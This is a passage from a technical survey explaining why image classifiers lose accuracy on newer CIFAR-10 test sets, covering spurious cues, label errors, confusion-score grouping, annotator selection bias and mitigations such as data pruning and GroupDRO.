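On CIFAR-10, the formula predicted the margins very accurately for new random halves. The researchers checked this by training 100 networks on the same half and averaging their results, which removed most of the chance variation. The accuracy is surprising because the formula only adds up separate weights for the training images, while training a network is far from linear.

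If networks call a plane a ship, the training images with the most negative weights would probably be ships. The same would be true of a real ship with the label "plane", so the researcher has to look at what those ships share with the test picture. If they have similar water but different shapes, the sea is the likely cause, whereas a matching hull and deck suggests that the label is wrong. The researcher again judges this by eye, but on pictures selected by their measured effect. The weights can't separate the two causes if the same training images share both the water and the shape with the test picture.

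### Looking for what the failures have in common

A label error may affect a single picture, but a spurious cue should cause similar errors in many. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) uses this to search for patterns. The method converts each image of a class into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, using CLIP. It then finds the flat boundary that best separates the images the network classified correctly from those it misclassified:

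$$d(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$$

The sign of $d(x)$ shows which side of the boundary $x$ is on, and the weights $w$ give the direction from failures to successes or the reverse. CLIP places pictures and sentences in the same space, so the method can also find captions that match this direction. For planes, a caption such as "a plane over water" at the failing end would suggest that the sea is linked to the failures.

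In tests on CelebA portraits, the method worked almost as well with features from another ImageNet network as with CLIP's. It worked less well with the tested network's own features, because the boundary then mostly reproduced that network's confidence. That network had also fitted all its training images, so the boundary marked every one of them as correct, including those from the rare group the method was supposed to find.

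Systematic label errors can produce a clear direction, but random ones should not. If many cars have the label "truck", the failures in the truck class will look like cars, and the caption will probably describe cars. A shared direction is therefore evidence of a common cause, which could be a cue or a systematic labelling error.

### One picture under each check

The table lists what to expect from each cause, based on the reasoning above. No single experiment has tested all of these expectations.

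| Cause | People's labels | New background | Training images with the most negative weights | Other failures in the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious cue of a rival class | Recorded label | Answer changes | Rival class, same background | Same background |
| Core feature of a rival class | Recorded label | Answer stays | Rival class, same body part | Same body part |
| Wrong label | Networks' answer | Answer stays | Rival class, same kind of object | No pattern, or objects of the rival class |
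| Object from none of the ten classes | Neither class | Answer may stay or vary | Objects that look similar | Same foreign object, if common |
| Object too unclear to name | No agreement | Networks may disagree | No clear group | Small or blurred objects |

A hypothetical picture labelled "plane" shows a narrow grey object on water, with no visible wings, and all ten networks classify it as "ship". If four of five workers choose "plane" after comparing the picture with clear examples of both classes, the label is probably right.

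The researcher next pastes the plane onto a different sea background, and all ten networks still classify it as a ship. On five neutral backgrounds, they usually classify it as a plane, but with low confidence. The training images that most reduce the plane's margin show ships of various shapes on open water, and many of the other misclassified planes are over the sea. All four results indicate that the networks relied on the water.

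If four workers had chosen "ship" and the networks had kept that answer on every background, a wrong label would have been more likely, because the networks would have needed only the object to give that answer. People and networks might still both have misidentified a wingless plane as a ship. A larger version of the photograph could settle the question. For ImageNet pictures in CINIC-10, the original can be traced from the file name, which records its category and image number.

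The hardest case is when the workers split, with two votes for "plane", two for "ship" and one for "neither". This lack of a majority was the most common result among the 54 label errors in the CIFAR-10 test set. Changing the background would still show whether the water led the networks to predict "ship", but not whether that prediction was wrong.

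## From errors on single images to the drop in accuracy

The accuracy of the networks in the 2022 study fell from 83 percent on CIFAR-10 to 71 percent on CIFAR-10.1, or 12 more errors per hundred images. A new test set can produce extra errors because it contains more images of kinds the networks already tended to misclassify, such as grey animals on white backgrounds. The networks may also make more mistakes on images that seem as easy as before, for instance because more of the planes are over the sea. To separate these effects, researchers have to group the images in both test sets by difficulty and compare the groups.

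### Two groups of images

Recht and colleagues described the simplest version of this idea. Suppose a model misclassifies a share $e$ of the easy images and a share $\kappa e$ of the hard ones, and hard images make up a share $h$ of the old test set and $h'$ of the new one. The model's error rates are then

$$\text{err}_{\text{old}} = e\,[1+(\kappa-1)h], \qquad \text{err}_{\text{new}} = e\,[1+(\kappa-1)h']$$

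Dividing one by the other removes $e$:

$$\text{err}_{\text{new}} = m\cdot\text{err}_{\text{old}}, \qquad m = \frac{1+(\kappa-1)h'}{1+(\kappa-1)h}$$

Accuracy is 1 minus the error rate, so

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = m\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{old}} + (1-m)$$

The last line of the derivation in the 2018 paper omits the constant $1-m$. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to their 30 models has a slope of $m = 1.62$, so without the constant, a model with 93 percent accuracy on the old images would have an impossible 151 percent accuracy on the new ones. With the constant, the predicted accuracy is 89 percent, which is still higher than the roughly 85 percent that such models achieved.

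A modest change in the mix of easy and hard images can produce a slope of 1.62. The share of hard images has to rise from 10 to 23 percent if their error rate is ten times that of easy images, or from 10 to 32 percent if it is five times as high. The slope alone is therefore not enough to determine the share of hard images in the new set.

The model also predicts, wrongly, that every classifier's error rate grows by the same factor. AlexNet's error rate grew from 18.0 to 31.1 percent, a factor of 1.7. The factor was 2.2 for a 15-layer VGG network and 3.1 for a network called DARC, whose error rate grew from 3.4 to 10.5 percent. Better classifiers probably improve faster on easy images than on hard ones, so $\kappa$ is not the same for all of them. Recht and colleagues offered the model to illustrate how a straight line can arise and did not claim that it describes the real test sets.

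### Forty groups of images

Şimşek and colleagues replaced the two imagined groups with 40 measured ones. They divided the range of the confusion score, from 0 to 2.30, into 40 equal intervals about 0.058 wide. To predict a classifier's accuracy on an OOD test set, they then did the following:

1. Compute the scores of all images, ID and OOD, with an ensemble of ResNets.
2. Measure the classifier's accuracy $A_i$ on the labelled ID test images in each group $i$.
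3. Count the share $q_i$ of the OOD images that falls in each group, which they call the participation ratio.
4. Add up the accuracies, weighted by these shares.

$$\text{predicted OOD accuracy} = \sum_{i=1}^{40} q_i A_i$$

The method needs no OOD labels, and the classifier can have a different architecture from the ResNets that supplied the scores. The method assumes that images with similar scores are interchangeable, whichever test set they come from.

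The following table uses invented numbers for three groups. It gives the errors a classifier would make on two test sets of 10,000 images each.

| Confusion score | Accuracy | Share of ID images | Share of OOD images | ID errors | OOD errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 210 | 150 |
| Middle | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 500 | 625 |
| High | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 600 | 1,500 |
| All images | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,310 | 2,275 |

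Accuracy is $0.70 \times 0.97 + 0.20 \times 0.75 + 0.10 \times 0.40 = 0.869$ on the ID set and 0.773 on the OOD set. It falls by almost 10 points although the classifier is equally accurate on both sets within each group. The classifier makes 965 more errors on the OOD set. It makes 900 more in the high-score group and 125 more in the middle group, but 60 fewer in the low-score group because that group is smaller.

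Şimşek and colleagues found this pattern in the real test sets. The lowest-scoring group makes up a much larger share of the CIFAR-10 test set than of the three OOD sets. Error rates rise with the score, and most of the additional errors are on high-score images. This held for ResNet-18, LeNet and feedforward networks.

This does not show that shared cues cause most of the drop. A high score shows that the networks were uncertain, which can happen because the object is blurred, its typical parts are missing, or a helpful spurious cue is absent. For example, a plane against a grey wall may get a higher score than the same plane in a blue sky. The forty groups describe where the additional errors are, but it is still unknown why the new sets contain more high-score images.

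### How good the predictions are

Şimşek and colleagues compared predicted and actual accuracies for 300 feedforward networks, 70 LeNets and 40 ResNets. They plot the comparison but don't report an average error. The predictions are close to the actual accuracies for CIFAR-10.1 and worst for CINIC-10, where they are too high.

Şimşek and colleagues also tried entropies from single epochs in place of the averaged score. Very early in training, even easy images look difficult and the predictions are too low, while entropies from late epochs make the predictions too high. Epoch 5 gave the best results. They suggest that at about this point the networks stop learning features and start memorising individual images.

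The success at epoch 5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers could only identify epoch 5 as the best choice by comparing the predictions with the actual OOD accuracies, which requires OOD labels. The end of the fast early phase, when the test loss begins to rise, can be found without those labels. A fair test would commit in advance to using the epoch where that phase ends, and then check the predictions on a test set that wasn't used to choose this rule.

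### Errors that a changed mix cannot predict

The predictions go wrong when a group's accuracy differs between the test sets. If $p_i$ is the share of ID images in group $i$ and $A_i'$ is the accuracy on the OOD images in that group, the whole drop is

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} - \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)A_i + \sum_i q_i (A_i - A_i')$$

The left-hand sum is the effect of the changed mix of groups, which the method predicts. The right-hand sum is the loss of accuracy within groups, which the method assumes to be zero.

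A rival class's cue adds to this loss. All ten networks may confidently call a plane over the sea a ship, so the image gets a low score and joins the group with 97 percent accuracy. In the example above, suppose such errors become three times as common among low-score images, lowering the group's accuracy from 97 to 91 percent. The group makes up half of the OOD set, so overall accuracy falls by another 3 points, to about 74 percent. The method would still predict 77 percent, because the scores have not changed. A car labeled "truck" has the same effect.

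Şimşek and colleagues say their method leaves out two kinds of error, those from class-specific spurious correlations and those from wrong labels. They take its success on CIFAR-10.1 as a sign that this set has few of either, and they attribute its failure on CINIC-10 mainly to wrong labels. But we can't tell from a poor prediction which of the two caused it, and a poor prediction would also result if objects in CINIC-10 looked different from those in CIFAR-10 at the same score.

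CIFAR-10.2 shows why the groups are more informative than the mean score. Its mean score is slightly lower than that of CIFAR-10.1, yet the networks were 2 points less accurate on it. To see how this can happen, one needs to know how accuracy depends on the score. In preliminary observations, Şimşek and colleagues found that the accuracy of a classifier on images with score $s$ roughly follows

$$A(s) = 10^{\,a-1}\,e^{-a s},$$

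where $a$ is between 0 and 1 and is larger for more capable networks. For $a = 1$ the accuracy is simply $e^{-s}$, which is 1 at a score of 0 and 0.1 at a score of 2.30. For $a = 0.8$ it starts at 0.63 and also ends at 0.1.

Suppose every image in a test set has a score of 0.5. With $a = 1$, accuracy is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61 percent. If instead half the images have a score of 0 and half a score of 1, the mean is still 0.5, but accuracy is 68 percent. CIFAR-10.2 could therefore have the lower accuracy because its scores are spread differently. Its images could also be misclassified more often than images with the same score in the other set, which would fit the many mislabelled images that Sarkar and colleagues noticed in CIFAR-10.2. The difference could also be due to chance, because 2 points is within the margin of error for sets of about 2,000 images each.

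### What the CINIC-10 figure covers

The 2022 study does not state whether its 57 percent accuracy on CINIC-10 includes the 10,000 test and 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10 in the test split. If it does, accuracy on the ImageNet pictures alone was only about 47 percent, as calculated earlier, and the drop from CIFAR-10 to those pictures was 36 points instead of 26. The method would also overestimate accuracy by more than it appears to, because almost all of the overestimate would come from the ImageNet pictures. Its prediction is correct by construction for the CIFAR-10 test images, and it can hardly be too high for the training images, which the networks always classify correctly. An overestimate of 7 points for the whole split, for example, would mean about 9 points for the ImageNet pictures alone.

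### Duplicates, tuning and extra training images

A changed mix and misleading cues are not the only candidates. Recht and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for the drop on CIFAR-10.1.

Near-duplicates of training images were removed more strictly from the new test set than from the original CIFAR-10 test set. About 800 images in the original test set show the same object in the same pose as a training image, and most classifiers got 99 to 100 percent of these right. Leaving them out would lower the score of a model with 93 percent overall accuracy to about 92.4 percent. Near-duplicates can therefore explain less than one of the eight percentage points that such a model lost on the new set.

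Each point of accuracy that models gained on the old test set came with about 1.6 points on the new one. This is evidence against another explanation for the drop, that years of tuning on the same test images inflated the old accuracies. The newest models had benefited most from any such tuning, so they should have gained little on the new images. Recht and colleagues also divided the old training images into five parts and tested models on each part in turn, after moving the original test images into the training set. Three models scored about as well as on the original test set, or slightly better, so the 10,000 original test images are not unusually easy for them.

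The training settings might have suited the old images but not the new ones, so the researchers tried a grid of learning rates, dropout ratios (dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training) and weight penalties for a VGG network. The best combination raised its accuracy on the new set only from 85.25 to 85.84 percent.

Finally, they added 1,010 of the new images to the 50,000 training images and tested the VGG network on the other 1,011. It scored 85.1 and 85.4 percent in two attempts, compared with 84.9 percent without the extra images. In the paper's main results, this network scored 85.3 percent, so there may have been no gain. They concluded that the two sets do not differ greatly. But the experiment could not have detected a small difference, because the new images made up only 2 percent of the training set and the margin of error with 1,011 test images is about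 2 points either way.

### The annotators' choices

Small differences in how people choose pictures for a test set can change the mix of pictures in it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, examined this effect in ImageNet-v2, the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues made in 2019.

To make the new pictures as clear as the old ones, Recht and colleagues showed each candidate to about ten annotators and recorded its selection frequency, the share of annotators who accepted the label. They then chose pictures so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test set.

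With ten annotators, the measured frequency depends partly on luck. The candidates came from the photo site Flickr and had not yet been filtered, so most were less clear than ImageNet pictures. If eight of ten people accepted a picture, the result was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr picture than for an ImageNet one. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that always land heads, which look rigged but are still fair.

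They also worked out a simplified case in which the true frequencies of Flickr and ImageNet pictures follow two related distributions, $p_{\text{Flickr}}$ and $p_{\text{ImageNet}}$. After matching with $n$ annotators per picture, the new test set has the distribution

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{Flickr}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the shape of the Flickr distribution. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten annotators, 71 percent of the new set would be as clear as ImageNet and 29 percent only as clear as unfiltered Flickr pictures. This is again a mixture of easier and harder groups, produced by nothing more than noise in the selection.

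Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 annotators about each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the original pictures and 80.7 percent for the new ones, although the two sets were supposed to match. Weighting the new pictures by these measurements reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Two methods of correcting for the remaining noise reduced it further, to 4.6 and 3.6 points. By the last estimate, the difference in selection frequency accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, leaving 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5, for all other causes.

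These figures do not apply to CIFAR-10.1, because two of its creators chose the pictures by eye, without matching any measured frequencies. The same general risk exists, since they also selected from a larger and less clean collection. But they examined the new images that most models misclassified and found all of them recognisable. Miller and colleagues point out that people also do about equally well on the old and new sets. If the selection made CIFAR-10.1 harder, it did so much more for networks than for people.

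### Properties that carry no information about the class

A network can also fail because of a property that is unrelated to every label. For example, Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to images of all classes and made it brighter in the test images. Researchers call this kind of failure feature contamination when the weights that detect a useful feature also respond to an irrelevant one. Counting spurious correlations would not reveal such failures, because the property is not correlated with any label.

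CINIC-10 is the most likely of the three sets to have such a problem, since its pictures come from another source and a program shrank them from larger photographs. Darlow and colleagues compared pixel brightness in the two sources and found the distributions very similar but not identical. Overall brightness therefore probably doesn't have a large effect, but sharpness or noise could still differ. The 40-group method cannot isolate the effect, because contamination could either raise an image's score or cause a confident error.

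### Networks that never trained on CIFAR-10

Miller and colleagues came closest to separating the influence of the training images from the difficulty of the test images. They took networks trained only on ImageNet, tested them on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, and restricted their predictions to classes that correspond to those in CIFAR-10. These networks cannot have learned the peculiarities of the CIFAR-10 training set. If these peculiarities caused the whole drop in accuracy, the networks should be equally accurate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2.

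Networks trained only on ImageNet lost less accuracy than networks trained on CIFAR-10, but they still did worse on the new test set than on the original. Two CLIP models, also without training on CIFAR-10, fell in between. After further training on CIFAR-10, the ImageNet networks lost as much as the networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Miller and colleagues conclude that the drop comes partly from a bias that networks acquire in training and partly from images that are harder for current methods.

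The training bias includes spurious cues but may not be limited to them. Spurious cues also contribute to the remaining drop in accuracy, because ImageNet networks have learned their own. For example, if CIFAR-10.2 had fewer images of planes in blue skies, a network that learned to associate planes with blue skies from ImageNet would also lose accuracy.

### A straight line between old and new accuracy

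The drop is very regular across models. Miller and colleagues found that the regularity is clearest after applying the probit transformation. The probit of an accuracy $p$ is the value $z = \Phi^{-1}(p)$ below which a share $p$ of the area under a standard bell curve lies. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 97.7 percent becomes about 2, so the probit stretches the top of the scale, where accuracies are close together.

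The table applies it to models that Recht and colleagues tested in 2018, and to the stronger one that they added in 2019.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Drop in points | Drop after the probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, without augmentation | 82.0% | 68.9% | 13 | 0.42 |
| VGG, 15 layers | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| Shake-Shake with blanked-out squares | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 | 0.42 |
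| Stronger model from 2019 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |

As models improve, the drop in percentage points shrinks to less than a quarter of its size, while the drop in probit-transformed accuracy hardly changes, staying between 0.40 and 0.57 for all 30 models from 2018. The smaller point losses of better models are therefore not evidence that these models are more robust to the change of test set than their CIFAR-10 accuracy would suggest.

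Across about a thousand models, a straight line between the transformed accuracies explained 99.5 percent of the variation for CIFAR-10.1, 99.7 percent for CIFAR-10.2 and 99.1 percent for the 70,000 ImageNet pictures of CINIC-10. Networks stayed on the line when Miller and colleagues varied network size, settings, training length or the number of training images. This suggests that spurious cues did not often point to the wrong class in these test sets, because networks that rely on them more should otherwise have fallen well below the line.

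To explain the line, Miller and colleagues analysed a problem with two classes. Each image consists of a signal that indicates the class, plus random noise. In the new test set the signal is $\alpha$ times as strong, the noise is $\gamma$ times as strong, and the signal also moves a little in a random direction. For a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the inputs, they prove that

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}})$$

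The random movement has almost no effect, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly always at right angles to the one the classifier uses. The formula explains why very different classifiers can share a line. However, it implies a constant ratio between the transformed accuracies, while the ratio in the table rises from 0.54 for AlexNet to 0.79 for the 2019 model.

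### When better ID accuracy means worse OOD accuracy

For some changes to the test images, models' accuracies before and after the change do not fall close to a line. Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 test images and found that accuracy on the original images explained only 44 percent of the variation in accuracy on the noisy ones. When the noise had the same statistical structure as CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on the original images explained 93 percent. On Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue images, models with 95 percent accuracy on images from the hospitals in their training data scored between 50 and 95 percent on images from a new hospital.

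The relation can even reverse. Suppose a network follows the background in a share $w$ of images and the object in the rest, and the object leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time. If the background points to the right class in 95 percent of the ID images but only 20 percent of the OOD images, then

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} = 0.90 + 0.05\,w, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} = 0.90 - 0.70\,w$$

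Raising $w$ from 0 to 0.5 improves ID accuracy from 90 to 92.5 percent and lowers OOD accuracy from 90 to 55 percent. If the background indicated the correct class in 92 percent of the OOD images, both accuracies would rise. A spurious cue moves the two accuracies in opposite directions only when it becomes less reliable than the object in the OOD images.

Teney, Lin and colleagues demonstrated such reversals in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023). On Camelyon17, they retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, each with ten random starts and for one to ten epochs. In nearly all cases, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy.

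To cover a wider range, they also trained 24 last layers at once and added a penalty to the loss when two of them depended on the same features:

$$L_{\text{diversity}} = \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

Here $h$ is the list of features for image $x$, and $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ is the rate at which classifier $i$'s highest logit changes with each feature. Among the resulting models, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so the best OOD models were not the best ID models. Inverse relations between the two accuracies also appeared on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, whose test set pairs birds and backgrounds differently from its training set.

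They argue that earlier studies missed the pattern because of how those studies chose their models. When they kept only models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten pretrained networks together, the downward trends disappeared. This criticism applies less to the CIFAR-10 results, because Miller and colleagues tested networks after every epoch and the networks stayed on the line.

There are small signs of a trade-off in CIFAR-10 too. In one of the training runs by Şimşek and colleagues, accuracy peaked at epoch 170 on the CIFAR-10 test set but at epochs 120, 84 and 57 on CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC-10. Accuracy hardly changes this late in training, so the order could be due to chance. Teney and colleagues also cite Kaplun and colleagues, who found a set of images, CIFAR-10-Neg, on which models that do better on CIFAR-10 as a whole do worse. Average accuracy on a full test set can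 therefore follow the line even if accuracy on a small group of its images moves in the opposite direction.

### Predicting accuracy from agreement

Agreement between models is another possible explanation of the line. According to Teney and colleagues, Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra showed that a line results if images are about equally likely to occur in either test set and a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. The stronger model then correctly classifies nearly all the images that the weaker one does, plus some additional ones. If such additional images are 1.6 times as common in the new set, each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old set corresponds to a gain of 1.6 points on the new one. Şimşek and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, who found that smaller networks were more accurate than larger ones on rare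 groups.

Agreement between networks can also predict accuracy. Jiang and colleagues estimate the error rate of two networks, without any labels, from the share of images on which they disagree. The 40-group method also uses agreement, but it adds ID labels to measure how often networks are wrong when they agree. If 3 percent of low-score ID images are errors, it predicts that 3 percent of low-score OOD images will be errors too. The disagreement rate does not account for errors that two networks share, although on ordinary test images these can balance out in the way described earlier.

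Neither method detects when confident shared errors become more common. Şimşek and colleagues therefore expect disagreement to predict CINIC-10 accuracy poorly, but they did not test this. They also cite Vedantam and colleagues, who compared many predictors and found that ID accuracy and the mean entropy of a test set correlated best with OOD accuracy. A predictor that correlates strongly with accuracy ranks test sets or models correctly, but its predicted accuracy can still be several points off.

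Confident shared errors may also explain why most of the label-free methods in the comparison by Yu and colleagues worked on artificially corrupted images but failed on natural changes. Corruption such as blur usually makes networks less certain, which these methods can measure. But networks may stay just as certain when a plane appears against the sea instead of the sky.

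## What reduces each kind of error

In the invented example of a faint plane over the sea, the water added 3 to the logit for "ship" and the plane's own features added 1 to the logit for "plane". Lowering the first number or raising the second can correct the error. The same two changes are possible for a faint dog on a white background, but that background supports four wrong classes. This suggests correcting errors from a rival class's cue by reducing the weight on the cue, and errors from shared cues by improving the core features. The table shows the effect of both changes on three of the earlier pictures.

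| Picture | No change | Cue contributes nothing | Core features contribute 1.5 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint plane over the sea | ship 0.65, plane 0.09 | plane 0.23, all others 0.09 | ship 0.50, plane 0.30 |
| Faint dog on white | four others 0.20, dog 0.07 | dog 0.23, all others 0.09 | dog 0.26, four others 0.16 |
| Dog with no visible features on white | four others 0.21, dog 0.03 | all ten 0.10 | four others 0.19, dog 0.11 |

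Removing the cue corrects both faint pictures, so the rule is too strict. It holds only for the last dog, where removing the white background leaves the network guessing among ten classes. To classify that picture correctly, the network has to detect something it now misses.

### Adding variety to the training images

Cutout blanks out a random square in each training image and requires no knowledge of the spurious cues. When the square hides the most distinctive part of an object, the network has to learn from the other parts. When it covers some of the background, the network can rely less on the background.

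Recht and colleagues (2018) found that Cutout raised one model's accuracy by 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10.1, where their fitted line predicts a gain of only 0.2 points. But this is a single comparison, the 1.5-point gain amounts to about 30 images, and nobody checked whether those images had misleading backgrounds or partly hidden objects.

Ordinary augmentation, such as flips and small shifts, probably matters more. The VGG and ResNet models of 2018 made about half as many errors on CIFAR-10.1 as the networks in the 2022 study, which were trained without augmentation, but other training settings also differed. Both results lie close to the same line, so they are not evidence that augmentation affects spurious cues in particular.

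*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) describes a more controlled experiment with the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10. The researchers planted a cue in some of the pictures, at one position for cats and another for dogs. Moving the cue at random improved test accuracy, sometimes even when the positions for the two classes still did not overlap. Cropping the whole picture at random could improve it further. According to the researchers, cropping weakens the class-specific cue and also moves parts of the animal, which strengthens core features that the network would otherwise learn poorly.

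### Removing a few training images

Deleting every picture that contains the cue would require finding them all. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) found that a small fraction of these pictures causes most of the harm.

The researchers use CIFAR-10S, a version of CIFAR-10 in which some training images of one class have a line drawn through the centre. At test time, every image of a second class has the line, and the researchers count how many of these images the network assigns to the first class. This count measures the effect of the line more specifically than accuracy does, because accuracy can also be low if the network never learned the second class well.

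Before drawing any lines, they measured how hard each image was. They trained a 20-layer ResNet briefly on ordinary CIFAR-10 and computed

$$\lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $y$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If the network gives 0.9 to the correct class and 0.1 to one other, the value is 0.14. With 0.2 and 0.8 it is 1.13.

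They then drew the line on only 100 images, 2 percent of the class. Drawing it on the hardest images caused many errors of the kind they were counting, while drawing it on the easiest caused few or none.

The training dynamics described earlier make this plausible. If the network gives the correct class of an easy image a probability of 0.98, the error is only 0.02, and the weights for the line barely change. If it gives the correct class of a hard image a probability of 0.3, the error is 0.7, which makes the update 35 times as large for every weight that could help, including the weights for the line.

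Their method removes a small subset of the training data that contains the harmful images, and it does not require anyone to label the cue. They report that it matches or exceeds earlier methods even on data where the cue is easy to detect. According to the university's announcement (NC State, 2025), it has no significant adverse effects.

Pruning has to happen before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested methods meant to make a trained network forget particular images, but they left the spurious correlation about as strong as before on all three datasets.

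The choice of which images to prune also matters. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DRoP* that existing pruning algorithms can produce highly biased classifiers. For shared cues, another concern is that pruning could remove hard images, such as those of small grey animals and half-hidden planes, which a network needs to learn faint core features. No experiment here addresses this concern.

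Mulchandani and Kim also used Hard ImageNet, in which several classes share a natural cue. Its pictures of skis and of dog sleds both contain snow, trees and people. Networks labelled some dog sleds "ski" but no skis "dog sled". A cue that two classes share can evidently act as a cue for only one of them.

### Giving more weight to the worst group

Group methods divide the training images by label and cue, for example into planes over the sea, planes elsewhere, ships at sea and ships elsewhere. GroupDRO, one of the methods tried on the dog pictures of Spawrious, then minimises the loss of the group that is doing worst:

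$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$, and $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$. Forming these groups requires knowing which images contain the cue. With ten classes, one yes-or-no cue gives 20 groups and five such cues give 320, many of them nearly empty.

The invented counts from earlier show why this approach suits class-specific cues. Counting each plane and bird over the sea 18 times would lower the probability of "ship" given the sea from 0.90 to 0.33, so the sea would no longer make "ship" more likely than "plane". For white backgrounds, weights of only 1 to 1.5 would even out the four classes, moving their probabilities from between 0.20 and 0.30 to 0.25 each. A white background would still count against "dog", because there are no images of dogs on white backgrounds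 to reweight.

GroupDRO's results on Spawrious do not clearly confirm this expectation. It beat ordinary training by an average of 2.7 points on the one-to-one versions, where each breed has its own background, and 2.1 points on the many-to-many versions. The groups were two whole training sets rather than combinations of breed and background, so GroupDRO had less information than usual.

Several methods try to guess the groups. One trains a first network and assumes that the images it misclassifies contradict the cue. This works when the cue is so strong that the network learns it before anything else. Mulchandani and Kim describe a case where it fails. They trained a network to tell men from women on portraits in which 10 percent of the men and none of the women wore glasses. The network became much less accurate on women with glasses, but its training accuracy did not reveal which portraits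 contained glasses, even when half the men wore them.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared three such methods without using labels for the cue, and chose all settings by in-distribution accuracy, as a developer who does not know the cue would have to. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 32.2 percent with ordinary training and between 28.9 and 32.9 percent with the three methods. On CelebA, one method raised it from 50.5 to 68.9 percent and the other two lowered it. The method that raised it only balanced the classes, which helped because blond hair is rare in the data and blond men are even rarer.

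### Larger training steps

Training with a large learning rate doesn't require labels for the cue either, but it does require some training images that contradict the cue. Barsbey and colleagues attribute part of the effect to confident mistakes. These come from the logits, which grow faster with larger steps.

Suppose that 90 images agree with the cue and 10 contradict it, and that the logit for the class the cue indicates is always 2 higher than the logit for the other class. Each image that agrees then has a loss of $\ln(1+e^{-2}) = 0.13$, and each one that contradicts has a loss of $\ln(1+e^{2}) = 2.13$. The 10 contradicting images account for 65 percent of the total loss. If all logits triple, the losses become 0.002 and 6.00, and those 10 images account for 99.6 percent. Training then depends almost entirely on them, much as it would if someone had identified them and increased their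 weight.

The paper proves this for two classes and a network that follows the cue completely. When the logits grow by a factor of $k$, the ratio of the two total losses grows in proportion to $k e^{\alpha k}$, where $\alpha$ is the margin on images whose cue agrees with their label.

The table gives the lowest and highest average accuracies over the learning rates tried. The test images in the first three rows pair cues with classes at random. The last row gives the accuracy of the worst group.

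| Data | Core feature and spurious cue | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit, colour | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | CIFAR-10 object, digit beside it | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object, type of corruption | ResNet-18 | 35.2% | 47.8% |
| CelebA | Hair colour, gender | Swin transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

The learning rate is easy to change and doing so gives large gains, although the objects in the two CIFAR-10 versions remain hard to recognise. For one feedforward network on MNIST-CIFAR, the learning rate made a difference of only 0.1 points.

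Barsbey and colleagues also looked for the effect in ordinary CIFAR-10, using test images that most networks trained with a large learning rate classified correctly and most trained with a small one did not. On these images, the small-rate networks responded more to the background, colour and texture, while the large-rate networks responded more to the object's outline. A network that started with a large rate and switched to a small one after 1,000 steps, or two epochs, kept nearly all the benefit. This fits the evidence that networks learn simple cues in the first few epochs.

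Each cue planted in these datasets points to a single class. A cue shared by several classes should trigger the mechanism less. If a network relies on a white background and assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of four classes, including deer, scaling up its logits keeps those probabilities equal, and the loss on a deer image stays near 1.39. Only images from outside those four classes, such as a dog on a white background, would produce confident errors for training to correct.

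### Adversarial training

An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing the pixels so slightly that people don't notice. Adversarial training uses such altered images during training. One might expect a network that withstands the attacks to rely on core features, but the opposite can happen. In 2022, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explained why for a model that predicts a number $Y$ from inputs $X$ with weights $\theta$. If the attacker can add any change $\delta$ up to size $\epsilon$, the worst squared error is

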